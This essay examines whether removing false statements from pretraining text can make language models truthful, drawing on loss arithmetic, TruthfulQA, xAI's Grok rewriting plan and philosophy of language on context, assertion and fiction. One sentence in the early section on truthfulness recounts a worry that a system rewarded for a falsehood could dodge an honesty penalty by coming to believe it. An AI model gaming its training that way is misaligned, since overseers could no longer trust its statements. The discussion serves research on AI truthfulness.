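# Why filtering falsehoods out of pretraining text cannot make a predictor truthful

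## What does the filtering proposal promise?

Truth filtering is the proposal to remove false statements from a language model's training text so that the model will make fewer false statements. A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. That writing contains superstitions, hoaxes, obsolete science and honest mistakes, and models repeat some of them when people ask questions. A group of researchers, most of them at Oxford, listed truth filtering among several measures in 2021, and in 2025 Elon Musk announced a far more sweeping version for his company xAI. Critics doubt that any such plan can produce a truthful model, and their first doubt concerns what a model learns from text.

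### Learning from text

The first and largest stage of training is *pretraining*. Software splits the corpus into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in the text, the model uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probabilities of the tokens that did come next. A *base model* is a model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. A *predictor* is any language model considered only as a source of probabilities for the next token.

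The quantity that pretraining drives down is the *log loss*:

L(q) = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens in the corpus, xᵢ is the token at position i, and q is the probability the model gave that token given all the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token that received probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that received 0.01 adds 4.6. A token that received zero makes the loss infinite, so confident misses raise the loss sharply.

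Suppose now that a corpus continues the words "Humans use" in only two ways:

- Humans use ten percent of their brains. (seven copies)
- Humans use all of their brains. (three copies)

The second sentence is the true one. Let q be the probability that a predictor gives to "ten" after "Humans use". The average loss at that position is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). Its slope is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which equals zero only at q = 0.7. The best possible predictor of this corpus therefore gives the myth 70% and the truth 30%, with a loss of 0.61. A predictor that gave the truth 99% would have a loss of 3.23. If the counts were swapped, the best value of q would be 0.3, even though the facts about brains would be the same.

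The result holds for any number of continuations. If p is their frequencies in the corpus, the average loss is the entropy of p, which the predictor cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Truth can affect this loss only through the frequencies, to the extent that people write true sentences more often than false ones.

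Real training falls short of this ideal case. Almost any passage longer than a few words occurs only once in a corpus, so a network has no counts to copy and must generalise from similar passages. Context also matters, since a sentence about brains tends to continue differently in a neurology lecture than in an advertisement for a memory course. Still, as a predictor improves, its predictions get closer to what people write in a given context, and where people mostly write something false, it becomes more likely to predict the falsehood.

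### Truthful and honest

What would it be for such a system to be truthful? Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define a truthful system as one that mostly succeeds in avoiding false statements, and an honest system as one that asserts nothing it does not believe. In their strongest forms these properties are conditionals, and a third property connects them:

- Truthful: for every S, if the system states S, then S is true.
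- Honest: for every S, if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: for every S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone is not enough, because an honest system that believes the ten-percent myth will state it. Deleting false text might bring a model closer to being undeluded, but it does nothing to ensure that the model states what it believes, if it believes anything.

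Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as the standard partly because of that last doubt. They were unsure what beliefs, if any, to ascribe to a model like OpenAI's GPT-3, then the leading example, whereas an outsider can check a statement against the world. They also worried that a system could get around a rule of honesty. If training rewards a false statement but penalises dishonesty, the system can earn the reward and avoid the penalty by coming to believe the falsehood.

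Under this definition, a system that states nothing is perfectly truthful, so any useful measure must account for how much a system tells people as well as how much of it is true. The definition also needs to be limited to statements about the real world made in reply to questions about the real world, so that a model doesn't fail by writing a dragon into a fairy tale at someone's request.

### Imitative falsehoods

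In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) distinguish two reasons why a language model gives false answers. The first is that it has learned its training text badly. For example, GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643. Better training should reduce such errors. The second is that the model has learned its training text well, and the text makes a false answer likely. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an *imitative falsehood*. The case for filtering the text starts with imitative falsehoods, because better training should make them more common.

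To look for the effect, the researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The questions covered 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers tried candidate questions on the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and discarded those it consistently got right, leaving 437. They wrote the other 380 from experience, without testing them on the model first. Each model then answered in its own words, always choosing the most likely next token, and the researchers judged whether its answers were literally true of the real world. They counted "I have no comment" as true but uninformative.

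The best result was 58% true answers, from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. A human participant with access to the web and a suggested two minutes per question reached 94%. What drew most attention was the effect of size. In two families, GPT-3 and the GPT-Neo/J models with their different training text, the largest model was the least truthful:

| Model | True | Informative | Both |
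|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-Neo/J, 125 million | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-Neo/J, 6 billion | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% |

In the last column, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly from the smallest model to the largest in both families, which qualifies the finding. Small models scored well on truth partly because their answers were less informative. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 said only that you smash a mirror, while the largest said you get seven years of bad luck. The helpful prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers but raised the share that were both true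 and informative by only about three percentage points.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the false answers were imitations or whether some odd form of the questions had caused large models to fail. They changed one to three words in each question, which turned it into ordinary trivia of the same form. On these controls, larger models were more truthful in every model family. Paraphrasing the original questions left the scores about the same. Both results point to the content of the questions as the cause, though the researchers acknowledged that they could not rule out subtler semantic weaknesses.

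The claim that larger models are less truthful has not held up as a generalisation. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues already reported newer models that improved with size among their largest versions. InstructGPT had received further training on human preferences, WebGPT could consult a search engine, and a model from Anthropic had been trained to behave as if given a prompt that asked for honesty. DeepMind's Gopher is the most relevant to filtering, because its makers had selected its pretraining text more heavily for high-quality, scientific sources. Gopher also did better than GPT-3, but it was larger, at 280 billion parameters, and more than half the questions had been selected to be hard for GPT-3 in particular, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much the selection of text contributed.

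By early 2025, the strongest assistants were close to human performance on a simplified version of the test. Base models also seemed to have begun to improve with size, although this is less certain for answers in a model's own words. Base models still scored far below assistants of equal general ability, which suggests that much of the gain comes from training after pretraining.

The benchmark itself has also been criticized. In its multiple-choice form, which many developers used because it needs no human judges, the true options differ superficially from the false ones; for instance, they open with a negation more often. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could exploit such regularities to reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions. A new version, released in response, offers one true and one false answer of similar form. Nearly all models did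 better on it than on the old one, so they had probably not been relying on the flaw. The criticism does not affect the figures in the table, which came from free answers judged by people, but a high multiple-choice score from before the revision is weaker evidence of truthfulness than it once seemed.

A false answer can still come from successful learning. If the frequencies in the text cause the error, changing them should help. Suppose we enlarge the earlier corpus to 70 copies of the myth and 30 of the truth. A filter that removes 90% of the false sentences and wrongly deletes 10% of the true ones leaves 7 copies of the myth and 27 of the truth. The best predictor of that corpus gives the myth a probability of 21%, so if it always produces the most likely continuation, it will now answer correctly every time. A filter that removes only half of the false sentences and none of the true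 ones leaves 35 copies of the myth and 30 of the truth, so the answer is still the myth. On this question, then, a filter can make mistakes and still succeed, as long as it leaves more copies of the truth than of the myth.

### Versions of the proposal

Developers have long filtered web text for quality, keeping text that resembles good writing or comes from respectable sources. GPT-3, for example, was trained partly on a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A *truth filter* instead removes text because a person or program has judged it false.

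Evans and colleagues described three ways of changing the training data to promote truthfulness. In the first, developers would commission accurate and explanatory texts, give more weight to textbooks, academic papers, legal texts and discussions among scientists, and give less weight to unreliable material. Giving a document less weight is a milder form of filtering, since it reduces the document's share of the counts without removing it entirely. The second is to keep doubtful text but attach evaluations of its truthfulness, so that a model could learn the evaluation along with the claim. The third is to add maps, pictures, sensor readings and databases, so that the model could check claims against something besides other people's sentences.

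A related approach leaves the training text alone and has the system look facts up in reliable sources when it answers. The problem then becomes choosing the sources, and Evans and colleagues thought this might be a useful way to divide it. They did not present any of these measures as sufficient. They expected developers to combine better data with prompts and further training, and said it was unclear how close such methods would come to making systems robustly truthful. They also warned that once AI systems write most of the text on the web, selecting the accurate part may become harder.

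In a post on X on 20 June 2025, Musk complained of "far too much garbage" in any model trained on uncorrected data (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). He had a bolder plan, in which xAI would use the next version of its chatbot, Grok, to produce a corrected corpus. Grok would add missing information and delete errors, and xAI would then retrain the model on the result (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*). Musk also asked users of X to send in "divisive facts" for the retraining, meaning statements that are politically incorrect but true.

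He gave more detail at the All-In Summit that September. Grok would identify what was true, partly true, false or missing in a Wikipedia page, book or website, then rewrite it. Telecomlive, in *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*, presented this as a way to clean up training data, whereas Fortune (2025) connected the remarks with Grokipedia, xAI's Grok-based encyclopedia, and with Grok's answers to users.

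Rewriting goes further than filtering because a rewriter must supply a true sentence as well as recognise the false one. In the small corpus, a perfect filter would only delete the seventy copies of the myth, while a perfect rewriter would turn them into seventy more copies of the truth. But the rewriter's mistakes also enter the corpus, and the next model learns to predict them like any other text.

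None of this coverage describes a Grok model that xAI has retrained on a corrected corpus, so the plan is best read as a stated intention. The closest public product is Grokipedia, which went online on 27 October 2025. Musk said that his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that many entries were almost wholly copied from Wikipedia and that, where they differed, the information and sourcing were prone to error. Adair (2026) also found many errors in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, though he credited the site with being good at finding obscure details. A training corpus can tolerate errors that would be embarrassing in an encyclopedia. Still, Grokipedia is a public test of whether Grok can correct existing text, which the whole plan depends on,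 and Grok has introduced errors of its own in the process.

### Four claims

Disputes about truth filters tend to run together four claims that need separate arguments:

1. Nobody can properly define a truth filter, because truth does not belong to stretches of text.
2. Even a perfect truth filter would not make a predictor truthful.
3. A truth filter would cost the model some of its capability.
4. A truth filter would reduce some false outputs.

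The objection about definition is a philosophical one about what the filter is supposed to sort. If it is right, no perfect filter is possible, though a crude one might still delete most copies of the ten-percent myth, much as a spam filter works without a definition of spam. A separate objection is that even a perfect filter would not guarantee a truthful model, and proofs that clean data can still yield errors belong to that argument. Whether filtering reduces capability has to be tested by training models on the same text with and without the suspect part and seeing what the filtered one can no longer do.

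The claim that filtering would reduce some false outputs is the most modest of the four, and it is consistent with the other three. The arithmetic of log loss gives a reason to believe it. Filtering can be useful even if perfect filtering falls short, though making a model repeat some popular myth less often does not make it truthful. TruthfulQA supports only this modest claim, and only indirectly, because Lin and colleagues varied model size and prompt wording but never trained a model on a corpus with the myths removed.

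## Can a piece of text be true or false on its own?

Many philosophers of language deny that a sentence can be true or false on its own, because people can use the same sentence to say different things, some true and some false. A truth filter needs something in the text that can be true or false, so if these philosophers are right, sentences are the wrong things for it to sort.

### Sentences, utterances and propositions

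P. F. Strawson argued in "On Referring" (1950) that a sentence is true or false only as used on a particular occasion. His example was "The king of France is wise". If one man said this in the reign of Louis XIV and another in the reign of Louis XV, they would be talking about different kings, so one could have said something true and the other something false. Someone who says it in earnest today says nothing true or false, in Strawson's view, because there is no king of France.

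We therefore need three terms. A *sentence* is a string of words with a meaning in some language. An *utterance* is an act of speaking or writing a sentence on a particular occasion. A *proposition* is what the speaker or writer says with the sentence on that occasion, and only the proposition is true or false. (Strawson spoke of the "use" of a sentence.) People also utter sentences without asserting them, for example in novels and jokes, but the difficulty here arises even if every writer is sincere.

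David Kaplan worked out the mechanism in "Demonstratives", which circulated from 1977 and appeared in print in 1989. His subject was *indexicals*, words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference shifts with the occasion. The meaning of "I" is a rule: it refers to whoever is speaking. Kaplan called such a rule the *character* of an expression. Character and context together fix what he called the *content*, roughly the proposition, and the content and the state of the world together fix a truth value. In a simplified form:

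T(s, a, t, l, w) = V(C(s, a, t, l), w)

Here s is the sentence, a the speaker, t the time, l the place and w the world, meaning the way things are. C gives the proposition, V checks it against the world, and T is the resulting truth value. Take the string "I am the president of this country" and change one argument at a time:

| Speaker | Time | Place | World | Truth value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
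| Barack Obama | June 2009 | United States | actual | true |
| Joe Biden | June 2009 | United States | actual | false |
| Barack Obama | June 2019 | United States | actual | false |
| Barack Obama | June 2009 | France | actual | false |
| Barack Obama | June 2009 | United States | John McCain won in 2008 | false |

The string is the same in all five rows. In the second, third and fourth, changing the speaker, time or place changes the proposition. The last row expresses the same proposition as the first, but the facts make it false.

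A filter that reads only the string must treat identical copies alike, so if some copies are true and others false, it will misclassify one group. Suppose a corpus contains 100 copies of "We won last night", 80 of them true. The filter can keep them all, including the 20 false ones, or delete them all, including the 80 true ones. In general, if a share r of the copies is true, the filter's error rate on that string is at least the smaller of r and 1 − r.

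Some sentences have the same truth value no matter who utters them or when. W. V. Quine called these sentences *eternal* in *Word and Object* (1960). You can often make an ordinary sentence eternal by replacing pronouns and words like "now" with names and dates, and by reading the verb as tenseless, as in "Barack Obama is president of the United States in June 2009". The ten-percent myth about brains and a claim about the product of 1241 and 123 are already close to eternal, so the earlier arithmetic did not need to account for who wrote each true or false copy. But the truth of much of the text in a web corpus depends on who wrote it and when.

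### Is the context really missing?

A filter could read the whole document rather than isolated strings, and so could the model. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) argued in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that this would not be enough. Their report, written mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, gives several reasons to expect falsehoods even from powerful models. One is that "I like you", "the sun is shining" and "Obama is president" can each be correct or incorrect depending on who says it, where and when. Such context, they claimed, is not in the training data, so a model cannot learn it. They thought this arguably put a theoretical limit on what language models can achieve, since the models of the day had no connection to anything outside language.

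This is too strong as a general claim, because the document around a sentence often supplies the missing context. A newspaper report that calls Obama president usually carries a date, a letter that says "I like you" has a signature and a salutation, and a novel makes clear which character is speaking. Weidinger and colleagues have a better case with their other example, "The sun is shining," if it appears in an undated forum post, because nothing on the page may show when or where it was written.

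When context is available, a model can lower its pretraining loss by using it. Suppose a corpus has equal amounts of text from each year from 2009 to 2024, and the words "The American president is" are always followed by the name of the current president. Ignoring the January changeovers, half the continuations are Obama, a quarter are Trump and a quarter are Biden. Without any clue to the date, the best predictor assigns those names 50%, 25% and 25%, for an average loss of 1.04 nats. With the date, it can assign the right name 100%, and the loss at that position falls to zero. Any feature of the text that helps reveal the date, even its style, allows part of that reduction.

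Models pick up such clues about when a text was written. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave 13 base models prompts such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of a past verb ("was", "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). They took the first year for which the past forms were less likely as the model's implicit present. On average, it was 0.85 years from the date at which the model's training text ended, compared with 2.71 years for an older method based on how well a model predicts dated versions of Wikipedia articles. Counting which verb forms followed which years in the training text of two of the models gave similar dates, so the grammar of the text already contained information about when it was written.

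That result concerns a corpus as a whole, and a model could encode roughly when its corpus ended without encoding when any particular fact held. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) is closer to the Obama example. It tested 18 models on statements that paired a fact with a date. The five best ranked correct statements above incorrect ones with win rates of 72% to 83%. Across all 18, the probability of the right answer was highest for dates within the period when the fact held and declined gradually on either side. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, offer some evidence about the mechanism. They found attention heads, components that pass information between positions in a text, that contribute heavily to recalling facts tied to a year. Disabling these heads impaired that recall but left knowledge of unchanging facts intact.

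So models can learn how truth depends on time, at least for facts that appear with dates often enough in the text. But they still got 17% to 28% of the comparisons wrong, even though the statements were short and included the date. We should expect worse results when the reader has to infer the date, and results no better than guessing when the text contains no clue to it.

### True when written, or true now?

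Even with a date on every document, a developer would have to decide which date matters. A filter for what was *true when written* evaluates each sentence at the time of its utterance. A filter for what is *true now* evaluates the same words as if somebody were uttering them on the day of filtering. The two disagree in both directions:

| Sentence and date of writing | "True when written" filter | "True now" filter, October 2026 |
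|---|---|---|
| "Barack Obama is president", 2010 | keeps | deletes |
| "More than eight billion people are alive", 2015 | deletes | keeps |
| "Barack Obama became president in 2009", 2012 | keeps | keeps |
| "The Sun travels round the Earth", 1400 | deletes | deletes |

The last row shows the difference between being out of date and being wrong. The fifteenth-century astronomer had good reasons for his sentence, but it was false when he wrote it, so a filter for truth at the time of writing would remove it. Keeping whatever the best authorities of the day believed would be a third standard, and it would let back in much of the obsolete science that the proposal aims to remove.

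Some sentences don't fit clearly in either column. "Pluto is the ninth planet" was standard in textbooks until 2006, when the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. Pluto itself hadn't changed, so the old sentence could be read as false all along or as true in the sense the word had then. On the second reading, the language of the time is one more argument of the function T, and a filter that assumes today's meanings will delete sentences that were true when they were written.

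The "true now" filter does the most damage to news archives, diaries, almanacs and old reference books, because they describe in the present tense things that have since changed. Some sentences it keeps in October 2026 will also be false by the following spring, when the model will still be in use. Weidinger and colleagues raise a related worry, that a model without updates locks in what people knew at a single moment.

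The "true when written" filter keeps the archives, but it leaves a corpus full of sentences that seem to contradict one another. The corpus will include "Obama is president", "Trump is president" and "Biden is president", each from a different period. A predictor that can't determine which period applies will spread its probability over all three, as in the example with the loss of 1.04. Its answers to a question asked today may therefore be false, even though every sentence in the corpus was true when it was written.

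### Training on dated text

Researchers have been working on this problem for reasons that have little to do with truth filters. In an early approach, Dhingra and colleagues trained models on text together with its timestamp, so that users could ask for a fact as of a given year (*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, 2022). *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models of old Polish, describes the aim of this literature as closing the gap between the time of training and the time of use.

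Another approach is to train a separate model on each period. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this with small models and two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. To answer a dated question, the system switches off every model whose slice ends after that date and combines the predictions of the rest. This reduced errors that drew on knowledge from the future by up to 15% on a test of 10,000 questions. But a model trained on text from 2013 still contributes to an answer about 2024, so the answer can include facts that are no longer true.

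An ordinary model that is told the current year, and can repeat it, may still write as if it were the year its training text ended. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OLMo 2, an open model with about one billion parameters, by training it further on a smaller set of examples with the year stated in the prompt. They then told it that the current year was each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. When asked directly, the model gave the stated year 94.6% of the time. But its verb tense matched that year in only 1.7% of cases, and it always switched from "was" to "is" or "will" somewhere between 2019 and 2030. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, always named the year correctly but matched its tense to it only 53.3% of the time. Requiring an exact match is a severe test, and the prompts were artificial.

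Changing the model afterwards only partly worked. Fine-tuning it on text with every year shifted by a constant changed the year in its answers, but moved the year implied by its tenses to the target in only one of eight attempts. Editing the network's weights directly moved the year implied by its tenses to within six years of the target in all eight attempts, but barely changed the year in its answers. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, cites a similar argument by Underwood and colleagues that neither prompting nor fine-tuning removes anachronism from a modern model.

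People who need a model with no knowledge of anything after a certain date therefore tend to train one from scratch. Financial researchers do this to test forecasts fairly, since a model trained on accounts of a market crash can't be said to predict it. *Wieszcz-XIX* lists several families of such models, including TiMaGPT, whose twelve models have training text ending in successive years from 2011 to 2022. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) calls such models "vintage" and presents one with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text published before 1931.

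Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from digitised books. To check whether the cutoff had worked, they took 2,344 historical events from Wikipedia's timelines and measured how improbable each event's description was under each model. For the vintage models, descriptions became less probable around the cutoff and stayed so for later events. For Llama 3.1, a modern model, the probability was roughly flat across the timeline.

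They also asked the models to explain events and give the year. Under the strict standard, an answer needed the correct year and some correct information beyond what was in the question. The version of TypewriterLM that did best by this standard got 6.2% of the events before 1913 right and 0.1% of those after. Talkie got 34.5% right before its own cutoff and none after. Under a looser standard that ignored the year, TypewriterLM showed knowledge of 0.6% of later events and Talkie 0.9%. These leaks are small, but the models also failed on most of the earlier events, so the test isn't a sensitive way to detect knowledge of later ones.

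The source of the leaks matters more to a truth filter than their number. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's answers, about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes of long-running series. The library catalogue had dated each series by the year it began, so later volumes were mistaken for pre-1913 text. A "true when written" filter that relied on such a catalogue would check a sentence from the 1960s against the facts of the 1890s, and would delete true reports of events that happened after the catalogued date.

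Nobody filtered TypewriterLM's corpus for truth, but even a perfect filter for statements that were true when written would keep any statement from 1912 that George V is king. A model trained on the filtered text would probably name him when asked who the British king is, although he died in 1936. A model trained on recent web text can make the same kind of error for the same reason, but the error is less noticeable because most things have not changed since the latest text was written.

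### Rewriting sentences to stand alone

The best defense of the filter is that a program could first use the surrounding document to rewrite each sentence as something close to what Quine called an eternal sentence, one that stays true or false no matter who says it or when. For example, if an American newspaper of 24 March 2010 contains the sentence "He signed it yesterday", the program would rewrite it as "Barack Obama signed the Affordable Care Act on 23 March 2010", and the filter would check that version.

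The technique exists under the name *decontextualization*. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, define the task as rewriting a sentence, given its context, so that a reader can interpret it without the context and its meaning stays the same. They had people do this for sentences from Wikipedia and trained models on the results. *DnDScore* (2024) summarises the permitted edits:

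- Complete a name, or replace a pronoun with what it refers to.
- Remove words such as "however" that depend on the previous sentence.
- Add a phrase that supplies the missing scope, such as the place or event in question.
- Add background information.

If the rewriting works, the argument that no filter could avoid mistakes holds only for filters that are given the string alone. A filter that is also given enough context can label one copy of "We won last night" true and another false, because their rewritten versions name different teams and nights.

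Wikipedia sentences are relatively easy to rewrite so that they stand alone, because each article's title names its subject and the text rarely uses "I". Success there would be weak evidence that the method works on forum posts and chat logs, which make up the harder part of a web corpus. Some sentences can't be rewritten at all. *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (2024) uses a model trained on Choi and colleagues' data to sort sentences into those it can rewrite, those that need no rewriting and those for which rewriting is infeasible. The system passes the infeasible ones on unchanged. A fact-checker can skip these and check another claim, but a truth filter has to keep or delete every sentence, including those it can't properly call true or false.

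A rewriter that adds too little context leaves the sentence ambiguous, for instance when several people share a name. But adding too much introduces new claims that may be false, and the filter could then reject a true sentence because the rewriter got a background detail wrong. *DnDScore* describes work on this balance in biographies of people with ambiguous names. Systems tend to aim for small changes. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) instructs its model to stay close to the original form and lists attribution among the kinds of added information that may not make a sentence clearer. This approach is reasonable for a reader who wants to know what a sentence is about, but it is a drawback for a filter, because what has to be checked depends on whether a newspaper itself claims that sales doubled or only reports a company's claim.

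Even if all of this went well, the developer would still have to choose which version of the text to train on. If the rewritten sentences are used only for checking, the model trains on the original context-dependent text, minus whatever failed the check. If they replace the originals, the model trains on sentences that include names and dates, which may well help it distinguish between periods. Whether recording dates and sources in the text works better than deletion is a separate empirical question. But people will still ask "Who is the president?", and whether an answer is true depends on when and in which country they ask. Rewriting the corpus therefore removes the dependence on context from the training text but not from the conversation.

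### Does a model have propositions?

A more radical objection, from the philosopher Jakub Mácha of Masaryk University, is that even a perfect filter would not be enough, because language models have nothing inside them that could be true or false. His *Language Without Propositions* (2026) distinguishes two problems. The "truth source problem" is that neither the training text nor what users type is a reliable source of truths. The "truth representation problem" is that models represent meaning at the level of tokens, whereas truth is a property of propositions. Mácha argues that solving the first problem would not solve the second.

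Mácha treats a *hallucination*, a plausible false statement that a model produces, as a failure of truthful output. He argues that to produce only truths, a model must be able to represent truth, and that this requires representing propositions, which are what can be true or false. Current models, he says, have no adequate way to do this. As evidence he cites attempts to correct single facts after training. In one experiment, researchers edited a model that had given the capital of Namibia as "Namibia" so that it would answer "Windhoek". The edit also made the model less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. Mácha reasons that if the model stored each fact separately, one could be changed without affecting the others.

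The second step is open to doubt. A pocket calculator gives true answers to sums, yet nobody thinks it represents truth. Its circuits follow the rules of arithmetic, which is enough to get sums right. Mácha could fairly answer that open-ended talk about the world has no such simple rules. But then the need for an inner representation of truth is a conjecture about what such talk requires, and no longer follows from what truth is.

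The philosopher David Chalmers disputes the third step. According to Mácha, Chalmers holds that the middle layers of a network can store and combine facts, and that the best possible prediction of the next word may require generally true beliefs about the world. Mácha replies that the most probable continuation may not be the true one. He is right, as the brain myth shows. But a model that gives the myth the higher probability might still represent both the myth and the truth well. Its error would then come from the frequencies in its training text, which is Mácha's truth source problem again.

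He also concedes that current models do represent simple propositions, which weakens the thesis considerably. He writes that they spread each one over a vast number of vectors, the lists of numbers with which a network computes. His remedy is to give each of these propositions its own vector. The lack of separate storage would explain why correcting Namibia's capital also disturbed Russia's, and it is a good reason to be wary of editing facts one at a time. But it doesn't show that a model trained on better text couldn't learn what the text says.

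## What should a filter do with fiction, quotation, hypotheticals and sarcasm?

People often write false sentences without claiming they are true. A novelist describes a murder that never happened, a journalist quotes a minister's false statistic, and a mathematician assumes a false statement in order to refute it. Someone online answers a silly claim with "Sure, and the Moon is made of cheese." A developer who wants to filter for truth has to decide whether to remove such sentences from the corpus. The answer depends on whether the filter is meant to remove every false sentence or only those that the writer asserts as true.

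### Content and force

Philosophers distinguish the *content* of an utterance, which is the proposition it expresses, from its *force*, which is what the speaker does with that proposition. A speaker can *assert* it, which means putting it forward as true, or can ask about it, suppose it or joke with it.

The British philosopher Peter Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, credited the logician Gottlob Frege with the observation that a proposition can occur asserted in one place and unasserted in another and still be the same proposition. Geach called this the Frege point, and he showed that even the simplest inference in logic, *modus ponens*, depends on it:

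- If the bridge is closed, the train will be late.
- The bridge is closed.
- Therefore, the train will be late.

Someone who asserts the first line has not asserted that the bridge is closed, but someone who asserts the second line has. The argument is valid only if "the bridge is closed" has the same content in both lines. Adding "if" therefore changes whether the clause is asserted, but not its content.

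"Or" works similarly. "The bridge is closed or the driver is ill" is true when at least one half is true, so each half must have a truth value even though the speaker asserts neither. Geach used this against Oxford philosophers who held that a sentence has a truth value only when somebody uses it to make a statement. If he was right, a false sentence is still false when nobody asserts it, so a developer can't excuse it as neither true nor false.

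A word that marked assertions would help a filter, but Geach found none in ordinary language. "It is true that" doesn't work, because we can put "if" in front of it without asserting what follows, and Frege had to invent a sign for assertion in his logic. A few expressions do commit the speaker wherever they occur. "If she has pointed out that the bridge is closed, we can leave" commits the speaker to the bridge being closed, and "he fancies that the bridge is closed" commits the speaker to its being open. Apart from these, Geach found only a presumption that a sentence standing by itself between full stops in a work of nonfiction is an assertion, unless something indicates otherwise.

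Some philosophers have recently questioned whether anyone can separate force from content this neatly. But a filter has trouble even if we assume only that people sometimes commit to the truth of what they write and sometimes write the same words without that commitment. Geach's presumption would be a good rule for a program if exceptions were rare, but a web corpus has a great many.

### Fiction

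The American philosopher John Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compared a political report by Eileen Shanahan in the *New York Times* with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*, in which a Lieutenant Andrew Chase-White potters in a garden outside Dublin in April 1916. Both women wrote literal English in the indicative. Shanahan, however, was making assertions, and Searle listed the rules that an assertion has to meet:

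- The speaker commits herself to the truth of the proposition.
- She can provide evidence or reasons for it.
- It is not already obvious to both her and her audience.
- She commits herself to believing it.

If Shanahan breaks one of these rules, readers can complain that she was wrong, had no evidence, wasted their time or lied. None of those complaints makes sense against Murdoch, because it doesn't matter to her novel whether the lieutenant existed. Searle says she *pretends* to assert, without intending to deceive, as people do in charades. Her words keep their ordinary meanings, but a convention shared by author and reader suspends the usual commitments, which still apply to a liar.

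Searle concluded that no grammatical or semantic property of a text identifies it as fiction. In his view, the author's intention makes it fiction, so a novel and a fraudulent memoir could match word for word. A filter can still make good guesses, because novels have a recognisable style and usually a library record, and few news reports begin with someone's private thoughts. But these clues are only evidence of the author's intention, and satirical news sites deliberately remove most of them.

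A developer who exempts all novels from the filter, or deletes them all, ignores how much of a novel is about the real world. Searle identifies the factual part by asking what would count as a mistake. If Holmes and Watson go from Baker Street to Paddington Station by a geographically impossible route, Conan Doyle has made a mistake, but he made none by inventing Dr Watson. One sentence can therefore contain both a pretended reference to a detective and a real reference to a railway station. Searle also thought that the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, is a genuine assertion by Tolstoy, part of the novel but not of the story.

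The Holmes stories contain much of this real geography. For Londonist's *Mapping The London Of Sherlock Holmes*, the mapmaker reread all 60 stories and plotted every London location that could go on a map. Some are invented, and the London Museum describes the most famous, 221B Baker Street, as a fictional address on a real road. The historian David Cannadine told the Associated Press (2014) that Conan Doyle had not spent much time in London when he wrote the early stories and took their topography from a street atlas. A predictor trained on those stories therefore learns part of a Victorian atlas at second hand, and a filter that deletes every sentence about Holmes also deletes that part.

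Fiction also depends on facts it never states. The philosopher David Lewis (1978) proposed in *Truth in fiction* that a claim is true in a story if it is true in the worlds most like ours among those where somebody tells the story as known fact. Conan Doyle never mentions how many nostrils Holmes has, but worlds where he has two are more like ours than worlds where he has three, so he has two in the stories. On this account, facts about the real world also hold in a novel unless the novel contradicts them. Readers need ordinary knowledge to follow the plot, and for the same reason a predictor can lower its loss on a novel by learning ordinary facts.

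Lewis offered a variant that replaces the real world with the world as the story's original community believed it to be. On that version, the background of a novel from a city whose people blamed cholera on bad air includes bad air as the cause of cholera. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, Lewis (1983) argued that readers can learn real truths from stories, for example when a story makes them consider something they already had good evidence for. But an author may be mistaken or may exploit readers' trust, and readers whose evidence is misleading may believe a falsehood as soon as they read it. Even a filter that correctly identified every novel would still need a way to decide which of each novel's background assumptions to keep.

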